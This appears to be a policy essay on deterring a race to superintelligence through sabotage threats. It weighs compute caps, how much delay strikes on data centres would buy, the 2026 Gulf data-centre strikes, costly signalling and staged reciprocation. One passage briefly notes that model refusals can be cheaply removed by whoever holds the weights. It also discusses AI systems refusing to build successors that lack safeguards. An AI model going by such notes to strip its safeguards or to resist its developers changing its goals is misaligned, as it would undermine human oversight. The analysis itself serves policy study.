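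Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself. States would know just as little about their rivals without MAIM, and its inspections would help them learn more. They add that in most projections, automated research takes months or years, not days, to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They are right that giving up MAIM would not improve visibility, but a false alarm is more dangerous when a government has prepared an attack and publicly promised to carry it out. The inspections that would prevent false alarms are also the ones that, according to the circularity objection, are hard to obtain.

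### Automated research or concentrated compute

Hendrycks and colleagues' most frequent example of a red line is fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing research at 100 times human speed, with each generation designing the next. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. Little harmless activity would cross this line, since ordinary cloud services do not involve AI systems designing their successors.

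The weakness of such a threat is that it comes so late. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of research work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. A rival that expands in small steps is so dangerous here because going from 90% to 99% looks from outside like one more small step, but makes research ten times faster. These figures ignore the time that experiments spend waiting for chips, so real gains would be smaller.

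MIRI's essay proposes drawing red lines much earlier in AI development, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Crossing them would require a large, slow construction project that satellites can see. A rival that crossed a line would still need time to turn its chips into a dangerous AI, so the breakout time would be longer.

A rival's small steps are easier to respond to when they can be measured against a numerical limit. Suppose the limit is one million H100e per site, and a rival's campus holds 800,000 and grows by 50,000 a month. In principle, everyone can agree that it reaches the limit after four months, but in practice estimates have wide margins of error. If an observer's estimate might be 1.4 times too high, it would have to reach 1.4 million before the observer could be confident of a violation. At the same rate of growth, an accurate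 estimate would take another eight months to reach that figure, and the site would then be 40% over the limit. The rival could also spread the same chips over several smaller campuses, so a limit would have to cover the national total too.

A countable limit also does not settle whether any one step is worth fighting over. Few governments would bomb a data centre over an extra 50,000 H100e, and they would face the same choice a month later. A rival can exploit this by expanding in small steps, a tactic political analysts call salami slicing. Delaney describes how the United States could do so by gradually increasing its installed compute and the size of its training runs. He also notes that a threat can deter without an exact line, much as Russia avoids some incursions into NATO airspace without knowing which aircraft the alliance would shoot down.

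The bigger problem with a compute limit is that it would also restrict harmless use. Several commercial sites in the United States already exceed any limit low enough to be cautious, so demanding that they comply would be compellence rather than deterrence, since they would have to scale back. As ordinary demand for AI rises, a fixed limit would restrict more legitimate business, while better methods would let developers do more dangerous work below it.

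The two lines therefore suit different responses. Crossing a compute limit is a reasonable ground for demanding an explanation or an inspection, but a poor one for an attack, because most of what crosses it is harmless. Automated research would be a stronger justification for drastic action, but outsiders might recognise it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for using both, suggesting that inspections set up to watch for automated research could later support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

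### How much time sabotage would buy

Another objection is that the penalty may be too small to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. If so, the state has little more to lose by continuing.

Some simple algebra shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Let a project cost K and be worth V if it succeeds, and let s be the probability that sabotage stops it. Starting the project is worth (1 − s)V − K on average, and holding back is worth zero. The threat deters only if

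s > 1 − K/V.

If the prize is worth 20 times the cost of pursuing it, sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter a rival. If the attacker also does further harm equal to the value of the prize whenever sabotage succeeds, the required probability falls to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state that cannot rely on sabotage would be drawn towards broader punishment.

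Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, others would know its intentions. This is more modest than the original claim that a state had to assume rivals would disable its project before completion.

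One quantitative model estimates how long physical attacks on compute would delay each country in reaching superintelligence. It starts from a forecast of both countries' compute, in which China's share of the world total falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack. It also projects software improvements, which come faster when researchers have more chips. The model then removes some of a country's compute and calculates the delay, assuming that the country keeps building as planned, whatever the cost.

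A single attack that destroys 50 to 90% of a country's installed compute causes little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones. If sales have long doubled every nine months, the total stock doubles every nine months too, so a country whose factories and suppliers survive could replace everything it lost in about nine months.

Attacks on chip production cause much longer delays, but only if they come before a developer has the chips it needs. Combining the two kinds of attack makes the effect last longer, and repeatedly destroying new capacity works best. But in the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. An attacker would need to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, which the model's author considers enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China.

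The defender can also recover much of the loss by reorganising. In the model, a government can give nine-tenths of its surviving compute to the leading company and devote all of it to research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company could end up with more compute for research than it would otherwise have had.

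The results depend on extrapolated growth and on an untested account of how compute speeds up research. The model also leaves out cyberattacks, frightened investors and threats to other industries. Within those limits, it supports the critics who expect sabotage to delay a project without preventing it. It does less to weaken the modest version of MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years while states arrange something more stable. But inspections would be hard to negotiate in the years after an attack, because the victim would be busy protecting what it had left.

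### Data centres under attack in 2026

Military attacks on large data centres were mostly hypothetical when the debate over MAIM began. On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones struck two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike near a site in Bahrain damaged it. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. It was uncertain whether Iran had aimed at the AWS sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

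Another attack damaged a second AWS site in Bahrain in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

Data centres also show signs of damage in a second war. *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ*, a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News, describes satellite images that the analyst Brady Africk published in October 2026. The images show damaged roofs and repairs at two Russian data centres linked to the technology company Yandex.

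Recovery in the Gulf has been slow. The Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS then announced it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. A zone is one or more data centres physically separate from others nearby, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the rest. This separation has limits when an attack damages several sites in the same region, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. In Bahrain, AWS had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved in time, and it promised its next update for early 2027.

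Customers who left quickly did much better. Centrum.cz, a Czech news portal, reports that Careem, a Middle Eastern online platform, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. This is a single account from a secondary source, but it fits the general pattern that a service can survive the loss of a building if it has copies and spare capacity elsewhere. A company training a leading model might find this harder, because it could store copies of the model in another country but might not find tens of thousands of idle chips there.

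These attacks did not test MAIM, because the damaged sites provided general cloud services and Iran was fighting a war, not responding to a bid for superintelligence. They do show that a few strikes can put a data centre out of use for more than half a year, and that such damage need not stop a compute buildup. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite some delays and a sharp rise in insurance costs.

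The Emirati government may divide a planned five-gigawatt campus among sites across the country, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the government is also considering underground data centres. Both measures would make sabotage harder. Hendrycks and Khoja would read a rival's decision to fortify its sites as evidence of hostile intentions if the rival also refused to negotiate. That inference is weaker after 2026, because any owner of a large data centre has an ordinary reason to protect it.

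Iran has since explicitly threatened those who support AI infrastructure in the region. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI and data companies that aid attacks on Iran. Whether his warning applies to a company depends on what it does with its compute, but the same firms serve armies and ordinary customers, so an investor could hardly know which projects were safe. Construction had not broadly halted by late October, but Tahir Gok, a consultant who had ranked the Middle East among the strongest data-centre markets at the start of the year, now advised waiting to see what happened.

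## Which public commitments a rival has reason to believe

Iran's warning to investors in the Gulf was a public commitment to respond if others kept building. A government can also publicly commit to restrain itself, for instance by declaring a cap on its own compute. A rival has different reasons to doubt each kind of commitment.

A government has to carry out a threat only if the threat fails, so the rival must guess beforehand whether it would. The main doubt is whether the government would accept the losses it would suffer by acting. A promise to hold back, by contrast, must be kept continuously, and the temptation to break it grows with the advantage to be gained. And voters who would scorn a leader for an empty threat might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if it left their own country stronger.

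The assurance dilemma also applies to chip stockpiles. If a government stockpiles chips so that its companies could survive a supply war, a rival is more likely to believe its threat to start one. The rival is also less likely to believe its promise to stay under a cap, because the same chips could fill new data centres.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

A government that plans to break a commitment can announce it in the same words as one that plans to keep it. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because a government with other intentions would be less willing to take it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through. The usual example is voters' anger, which scholars call an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by spending money immediately, for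 example by mobilising troops.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities, so he added installment costs and reducible costs. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner cite his scheme in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study of costly signals in AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The last column below applies the scheme to a promise to limit compute.

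| Signal | When the government pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Compute example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A publicly declared national cap |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Cancelling a half-built data centre |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Paying for inspections year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Placing chips in escrow with a third country |

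Most real signals combine more than one type of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year.

Installment costs have two weaknesses. People give less weight to costs that are years away, and the government may stop paying. A ten-year promise to fund inspections might therefore need to be written into law, which is a way of tying hands.

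Quek's examples of reducible costs all concern threats. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation reduced the losses the United States would suffer in a war, though it did little to help it win one. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals were preparing for casualties, and the report reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement.

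A rival would have more reason to believe a threatened export ban if the government had compensated its chipmakers in advance for lost sales, because the ban would then be cheaper to impose. For a promise to hold back to be believable, the government instead needs to recover its money by not acting.

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

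| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost raised credibility only when X could recover it. Small costs of the other three kinds may have failed to do so because a half-hearted effort suggests weak resolve. Even a large installment cost did not make a signal significantly more credible than one with no cost.

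However, the steep rise for reducible costs is partly due to their low starting point. At the highest cost, they scored almost the same as tied hands. The respondents were also judging a threat of war, so the results are only indirect evidence about promises of restraint.

### Promising not to use a power one does not yet have

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a use they call "trampling". The promise would restrict how a state uses AI power without limiting how much compute it builds.

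One difficulty is that the United States would have to keep its promise after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This power shift problem is the AI version of Powell's argument about rising states. Other states normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but that works only if they still have the chance and the offender still needs them. Financial penalties could also become less effective, since a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy greatly enlarged by AI.

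The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In signalling models, a state's "type" is the set of traits that others cannot observe, which here means how much it would want to exploit dominance. Standard models hold type fixed, but elections replace leaders, and leaders who stay may want to exploit dominance more as it comes within reach. Nobody has held such power before, so a rival has no record of how officials behave when they have it.

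Patell and Guest express this second problem as a simple condition. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, *V* what it would lose if the United States trampled it, and *p* the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival holds its fire only if

p ≤ c/V.

If being dominated would be 20 times as bad for the rival as the war, it will accept at most a 5% chance that the other state abandons its commitment. Few democracies could promise that the chance of the next election reversing a commitment is that low.

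The condition assumes that the new leaders could act on their wishes. Patell and Guest use it to argue that type shift, such as a moderate government becoming aggressive, can undermine even tied hands, where a government faces a penalty for breaking its commitment. But in their own model, a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government would also restrain a moderate one that later became aggressive. The penalty may not restrain the new leaders if they want dominance more than anyone expected when setting it.

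### Why an aggressive state would pay the same price

In Patell and Guest's model, cancelling a project or burning money fails to prove peaceful intentions. An invented example shows why. Suppose a preventive war would reduce the signalling state's payoff by 10. Dominance is worth 30 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival will attack unless it sees the signal.

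A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 40, because it would avoid the war and then gain another 30. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government from posing as restrained would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs have the same defect, because the state bears them however it uses its power.

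The usual logic of sunk costs is that a state can show how much it cares about an ally by mobilising to defend it, since the state that cares most will spend most. Restraint reverses this logic, because the government that the rival has most reason to fear also gains most from looking harmless.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they change the government's later choice. If a government would lose at least 30 by dominating a rival, even an aggressive one would gain nothing by it. Both kinds of government would then send the signal, so the rival still could not tell which it faced, but it would no longer need to know. However, the loss must match the whole gain from dominance, and an angry electorate is unlikely to impose a penalty that large.

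A rival that doubts the danger needs less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival's estimated chance of being destroyed is 12.5%. If it considers destruction ten times as bad as preventive war, it attacks when that chance exceeds 10%. A signal that lowered only the last estimate, from 50% to 20%, would reduce the overall chance to 5%, and the rival would wait. The reassurance also need not be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

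For this more moderate case, Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures:

- The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.
- Developers could write that principle into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- Congress could require consultation before any first strike, including a covert one.
- The Pentagon could stop using an exemption that limits reports on some secret programmes to a handful of legislators, at least for weapons derived from AI.

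The last two give more people a chance to object before the promise is broken, which makes breaking it more politically damaging. But presidents have often used limited force without prior approval from Congress, and the Trump administration said it did not need approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. A new rule about AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close. Statements made in regular diplomacy carry less penalty if they prove false, but the meetings give a rival repeated chances to check whether American aims have changed.

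### Do audiences punish a broken promise?

The credibility of a declared cap depends on whether someone would punish the government for breaking it. Evidence from survey experiments on whether citizens would do so is mixed. Two experiments found that people disapprove of a leader who breaks a promise to keep the peace or stay out of a conflict, but a later replication of one did not find the effect.

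Foreign audiences seem to react more reliably, at least in their beliefs. In a May 2024 survey experiment, 1,515 American adults read about a hypothetical future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Half also learned that the buildup broke an earlier commitment, either China's "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War. Because everyone read about a buildup, comparing the two halves isolated the effect of the broken commitment.

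Respondents who knew of the broken promise rated China's future commitments 0.40 points less believable on a four-point scale. The drop for Japan was 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share who thought they would believe China in future fell by 18 percentage points. The share for Japan fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

The larger penalty for China suggests that people judge a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's. If other publics react the same way, a broken American pledge might do the least damage among America's allies, whose cooperation Washington values most. Respondents were not significantly less willing to work with either government, so the penalty was narrow.

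A record of keeping bargains can raise the credibility of a state's assurances more than military superiority lowers it. In the island-dispute experiment by Cebul and colleagues, reading that China had kept a bargain with Vietnam raised the credibility of China's assurances by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, while Chinese military superiority lowered it by about 0.18. Respondents who read about the kept bargain were also about 13% less willing to resist China's demand. A single past episode produced these effects, which is encouraging for a government that wants to start with a small pledge and keep it. However, a territorial bargain involves a smaller shift in power than the one Patell and Guest have in mind.

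Commitments to respond have more experimental support. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) reports a survey of 1,404 Americans, which found that people in a threatened country notice the political damage that a foreign leader would suffer for backing down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats were equally ready to penalise Donald Trump for making a threat and abandoning it.

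The historical evidence for audience costs is weaker. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. In Fearon's model, tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs, another reason to fear false alarms.

### Chips in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise, so the commitment doesn't depend on the public's anger. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising ways to create a reducible cost for restraint, though they call it speculative and far outside normal security policy.

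If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait for that date and then break its promise. A deposit of chips would not need to be returned, because their owners can use them remotely. American companies could run their AI systems on chips held indefinitely in a country that Washington does not control, and that country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

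Such a deposit would need constant topping up. If a country's stock of compute doubles every nine months, a deposit equal to 10% of the stock today would equal only 1.25% of it after 27 months. The agreement would have to set the deposit as a share of the total stock, and the host would then need to know how large that stock is.

A very powerful state might also take its property back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of a violation, so that the United States would have to strike the host and the adversary at once. But a host ready to act that quickly could destroy billions of dollars of equipment over a false alarm. The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf also suggest that a third party at war with the host could destroy the deposit even though the owner had kept its promise.

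The host must also be believable to both sides. An American ally might hesitate to destroy American chips, while a country that depended on China might be too eager to do so. Dividing the deposit among several hosts would limit the damage from one bad decision, but each host would have fewer chips it could threaten to destroy.

### Removing the option

A state could try to make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. A developer could remove dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new kinds of weapons, from its AI systems. It could also build systems that keep those capabilities but refuse to use them, even when the American government operates them. Hardware limits might one day enforce such rules, but the technology is immature.

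A model's refusals are unreliable today, and anyone with its weights can cheaply remove them. A rival would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model since it passed inspection. It would also need to know that the United States had no other powerful model hidden away, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country.

An AI that refuses every request for a weapon might still discover a dual-use material or biological method that human engineers could turn into one. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would block much of the ordinary science that makes powerful AI attractive, and few governments would accept it.

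The guarantee must also survive into successor systems, because AI helps to build the next generation of AI. In principle, each system could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee. But if each handover preserved the guarantee with 95% probability, the chance that it survived ten handovers would be about 60%. A guarantee that did survive could also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to change an AI's goals if they discover a mistake.

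The same idea applies to weapons, such as an "active shield" that could fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have a reason to make it register an attack that hadn't happened, and an adversary would want it to miss a real one. A weapon that stops working inside another country's territory would be easier to agree on, since it only has to detect its own location. But a rival would have little reason to feel safer if the rest of the arsenal had no such limit.

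### From using AI power to building compute

Patell and Guest deliberately leave out measures that would stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage. A cap on compute is such a measure, so not all of their conclusions apply to it.

The power shift problem is milder for a cap. A state that starts to exceed its cap is still about as strong as when it made the promise, and new buildings take roughly a year or more to complete, so its rivals have time to notice and respond while it still depends on them for trade and supplies.

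Suppose, as in the earlier example, that dominance is worth 30 to an aggressive government, and that rivals would detect and stop three out of four attempts to gain it by breaking the cap. The expected gain from breaking the cap falls to 7.5. If the government forfeits its deposit whenever it is caught, a deposit of 10 is enough to remove the incentive, whereas a promise about how it would use its power required a deposit of 30. This advantage depends on the quality of monitoring. If rivals detected and stopped only one attempt in four, the deposit would have to be 90.

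Sunk costs may also be more credible signals than in Patell and Guest's model, where the state loses money but is otherwise unchanged. Cancelling a data centre also reduces computing capacity, which a government bent on dominance should miss more than one that wanted it only for economic growth. But this holds only if total national capacity falls, which it does not if a company cancels one site and sends the same chips to another.

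Type shift remains a serious problem, because a new government could lift a compute cap in a day. But its companies would still need time to build more compute, so rivals would get a warning that they wouldn't get if that government decided to use an existing AI system aggressively. A cap is also easier to check than a model's capabilities.

A one-sided cap would weaken the state that adopts it, so a government is likely to make its cap conditional on the rival's conduct, perhaps in matching phases. The condition makes the cap less risky to adopt but easier to abandon, because either side can claim that the other broke the terms first.

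### A cap on compute beside new power contracts

Suppose a country has 15 million H100e and its government announces that the total will not rise for three years. Over the next six months, its companies sign contracts for 5,000 MW of electricity, with delivery starting in the second year. After cooling and other overhead, that would power another 4 to 5 million H100e if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, putting the country a quarter to a third over its cap.

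If a company reserves more electricity than it could use under the cap, a rival cannot attribute this to the replacement of old chips, because the cap counts processing power and newer chips usually need less electricity for the same amount of it. But the company might be reserving power long before it needs it because grid connections are scarce, or it might plan to resell the power. Its contract might also run for 15 years, most of them after the cap expires. Still, companies have their own money at stake and know their country's politics, so if they are preparing to exceed the cap, they may expect the government to give way.

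The contracts also weaken the pledge directly. Quek mentions in passing an inverse form of reducible cost, which makes a commitment more expensive to fulfil and so less credible. Power that companies must pay for but cannot use is such a cost. At an invented price of $60 per megawatt-hour, 5,000 MW of unused electricity would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Even if the government had been sincere at the start, companies facing that bill would press it to lift the cap, and each new contract would add to the pressure.

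The announcement alone offers little protection against this. It binds the government only if breaking the cap would hurt it politically, yet the companies, their investors and the towns expecting new jobs would all welcome a reversal. An executive's public call for the industry to slow down would not change much while the same company kept signing contracts. A rival that treats private companies as an extension of the state, as the Chinese military researchers did after AlphaGo, might even read the contracts as the government's real plan.

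Inspections would help more through the information they provide than through their expense, because they would show whether the new electricity was feeding AI chips. A deposit would change the incentives of the companies doing the building. The government could require each company to place money or chips in escrow, which the company would forfeit if it exceeded its share of the national cap. Without such shares, each company could claim that another had used up the limit.

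The government could also change the law to let companies suspend power contracts without penalty while the cap lasts, and it could forbid grid operators to connect any site above its share. A government that meant to keep the cap would lose little by taking these steps, because the extra sites would stay switched off anyway, but one that planned to break it would lose the head start that the contracts provide. A rival would therefore have good reason to doubt a declared cap if the government refused to take these steps.

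## Reversible and staged measures

A one-sided cap on compute is less risky if the government can undo it at a known cost and within a known time, although cancelling it does not undo all its effects. The government can also act in stages, taking each step only after the rival has responded to the last.

### Law, equipment and adaptation

A government can reverse a measure in law within a day. In November 2025, for example, Washington began a one-year suspension of an export rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The physical effects take longer to reverse. A company might restart idle chips within days, but if it has cancelled a building, it may need a year or more to put up another. If it has destroyed chips, it has to buy new ones.

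The rival's adaptation may be impossible to reverse. If a government bans chip exports, its rival may respond by subsidising chip factories at home. Lifting the ban does not close those factories, and the rival's companies may keep buying from them in case foreign supplies stop again. Restraint can also lead to adaptation. If developers learn during a pause to train good models with fewer chips, they keep that knowledge afterwards, and any later limit on chips restricts them less.

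### Why an easy step reveals little

Steps that are easy to undo are safer to take, but they reveal less about intentions. A government planning a bid for dominance could stop installing chips for a week and lose almost nothing, so its rival would learn very little from the pause. Destroying a tenth of its chips would be more convincing, but it would also leave the government weaker if the rival did not respond.

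A long pause partly avoids this trade-off, because the government can end it at any time but cannot recover the lost months. If a country's compute would grow 2.5-fold a year, a six-month pause leaves it with about 37% less than it would have had, and the loss grows as the pause continues. But if companies keep buying chips and store them, they can install the stored chips when the pause ends and recover most of the loss. A rival should therefore find a halt in chip deliveries more convincing than a halt in installation.

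### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood designed a strategy around this trade-off and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Osgood wanted each step to be peaceful in itself and to offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side", according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper's report of his talk. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

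The strategy works as follows:

1. The government publicly announces a policy of reducing tension through a series of steps.
2. It announces each step in advance and invites the rival to respond in kind, without making the step conditional on a response.
3. It carries out the step on schedule and in a form that the rival can check.
4. It continues for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.
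5. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a larger step. If the rival exploits a concession, the government retaliates just enough to cancel the gain and then renews its offer.

Throughout, the government keeps enough military strength to defend itself. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) describes a laboratory version of the strategy, in which a programmed player faced volunteers over 30 rounds. The player declared its general intent, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when exploited.

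GRIT lets a government start making concessions without waiting for negotiators to agree, but a rival that expects the concessions to continue has a reason to accept them and give nothing back. Osgood guards against this by keeping the early concessions small. This limits the loss, but small concessions are also easier for a hostile government to copy.

### Kydd's model of trust

A small step is persuasive only if a hostile government would lose something by imitating it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) models how small opening gestures can build trust among more than two players.

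Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, model two governments over two rounds. In each round, both governments choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. In the second round, if both cooperate, a peaceful government gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1, and the other gets 1 if it is peaceful or 2 if it is hostile. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. The first-round payoffs are the same, multiplied by α, the size of the first step relative to the second.

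Let *t* be the probability each government assigns to the other being peaceful. Pretending to be peaceful in the first round lowers a hostile government's payoff by α, whatever its partner does. It gets α instead of 2α if its partner cooperates, and −α instead of zero if its partner doesn't. But pretending also gives it a chance *t* of gaining 2 in the second round by exploiting a trusting partner. It therefore pretends unless α is greater than 2*t*.

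A peaceful government that cooperates in the first round gains α immediately and 2 later if its partner is peaceful, but loses α if its partner is hostile. It takes the risk if *t*(α + 2) is greater than (1 − *t*)α. When *t* is below one half, the first step therefore separates peaceful governments from hostile ones if

2*t* < α < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Initial trust (*t*) | Smallest first step that a hostile government would refuse | Largest first step that a peaceful government would risk |
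|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd's optimistic result is that a suitable step exists no matter how low trust is. But with these payoffs, the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low, and no government knows exactly how much its rival trusts it. A government that misjudges this trust even slightly may choose a step that a hostile rival would copy or that a peaceful one would refuse.

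Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums. When the first step was a fifth the size of the second, fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round were peaceful, only slightly better than chance. The share rose to nearly 85% when the first step was twice the size of the second, but fewer people cooperated in that round. Peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first step was intermediate in size, as Kydd's theory predicts.

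However, they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, 60 to 80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after an intermediate-sized first step. A cabinet has more information and time than a student in a laboratory, but also more to lose.

The size of the final gain is a bigger problem for AI. Even with trust at 5%, the first step has to be worth at least a tenth of what a hostile government could gain at the end. If that gain is a decisive strategic advantage, a 90-day pause at one data centre is worth far less than that. Small steps can reveal a government's intentions for the next modest stage of a buildup, but not what it would do with a chance at dominance. A staged plan for compute therefore has to ensure that no single stage offers such a chance.

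### What happened when nuclear powers tried it

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again. It resumed testing within two days, and in October it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

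Either government could legally end the moratorium by announcing it, but they were not equally ready to test. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared a long series. The United States began underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In a pause on compute, a government could gain a similar head start by preparing sites and stockpiling chips.

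In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless another country did. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, which made the promise easier to check. The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (2014) recounts that two Soviet newspapers with 10 million readers printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming an American broadcast of it, and Khrushchev matched the halt. The Belfer Center's article credits Kennedy's step with leading directly to that summer's treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The article also lists reciprocal cuts in military budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for warheads.

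These events fit GRIT well, but Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both sides eight months earlier. The halt probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went further and faster. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground forces' short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. It would also remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had negotiated on and off for nine years before signing a strategic arms treaty that July.

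The initiatives combined reversible steps, such as storing warheads that a navy could later put back on ships, with irreversible ones, such as dismantling warheads. Their speed is weaker evidence for building trust in small steps, because relations were already good and both governments feared losing control of warheads as the Soviet Union fell apart. The initiatives also had no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

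The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how a threat can return automatically. In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and filled a reactor core with concrete. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to make enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

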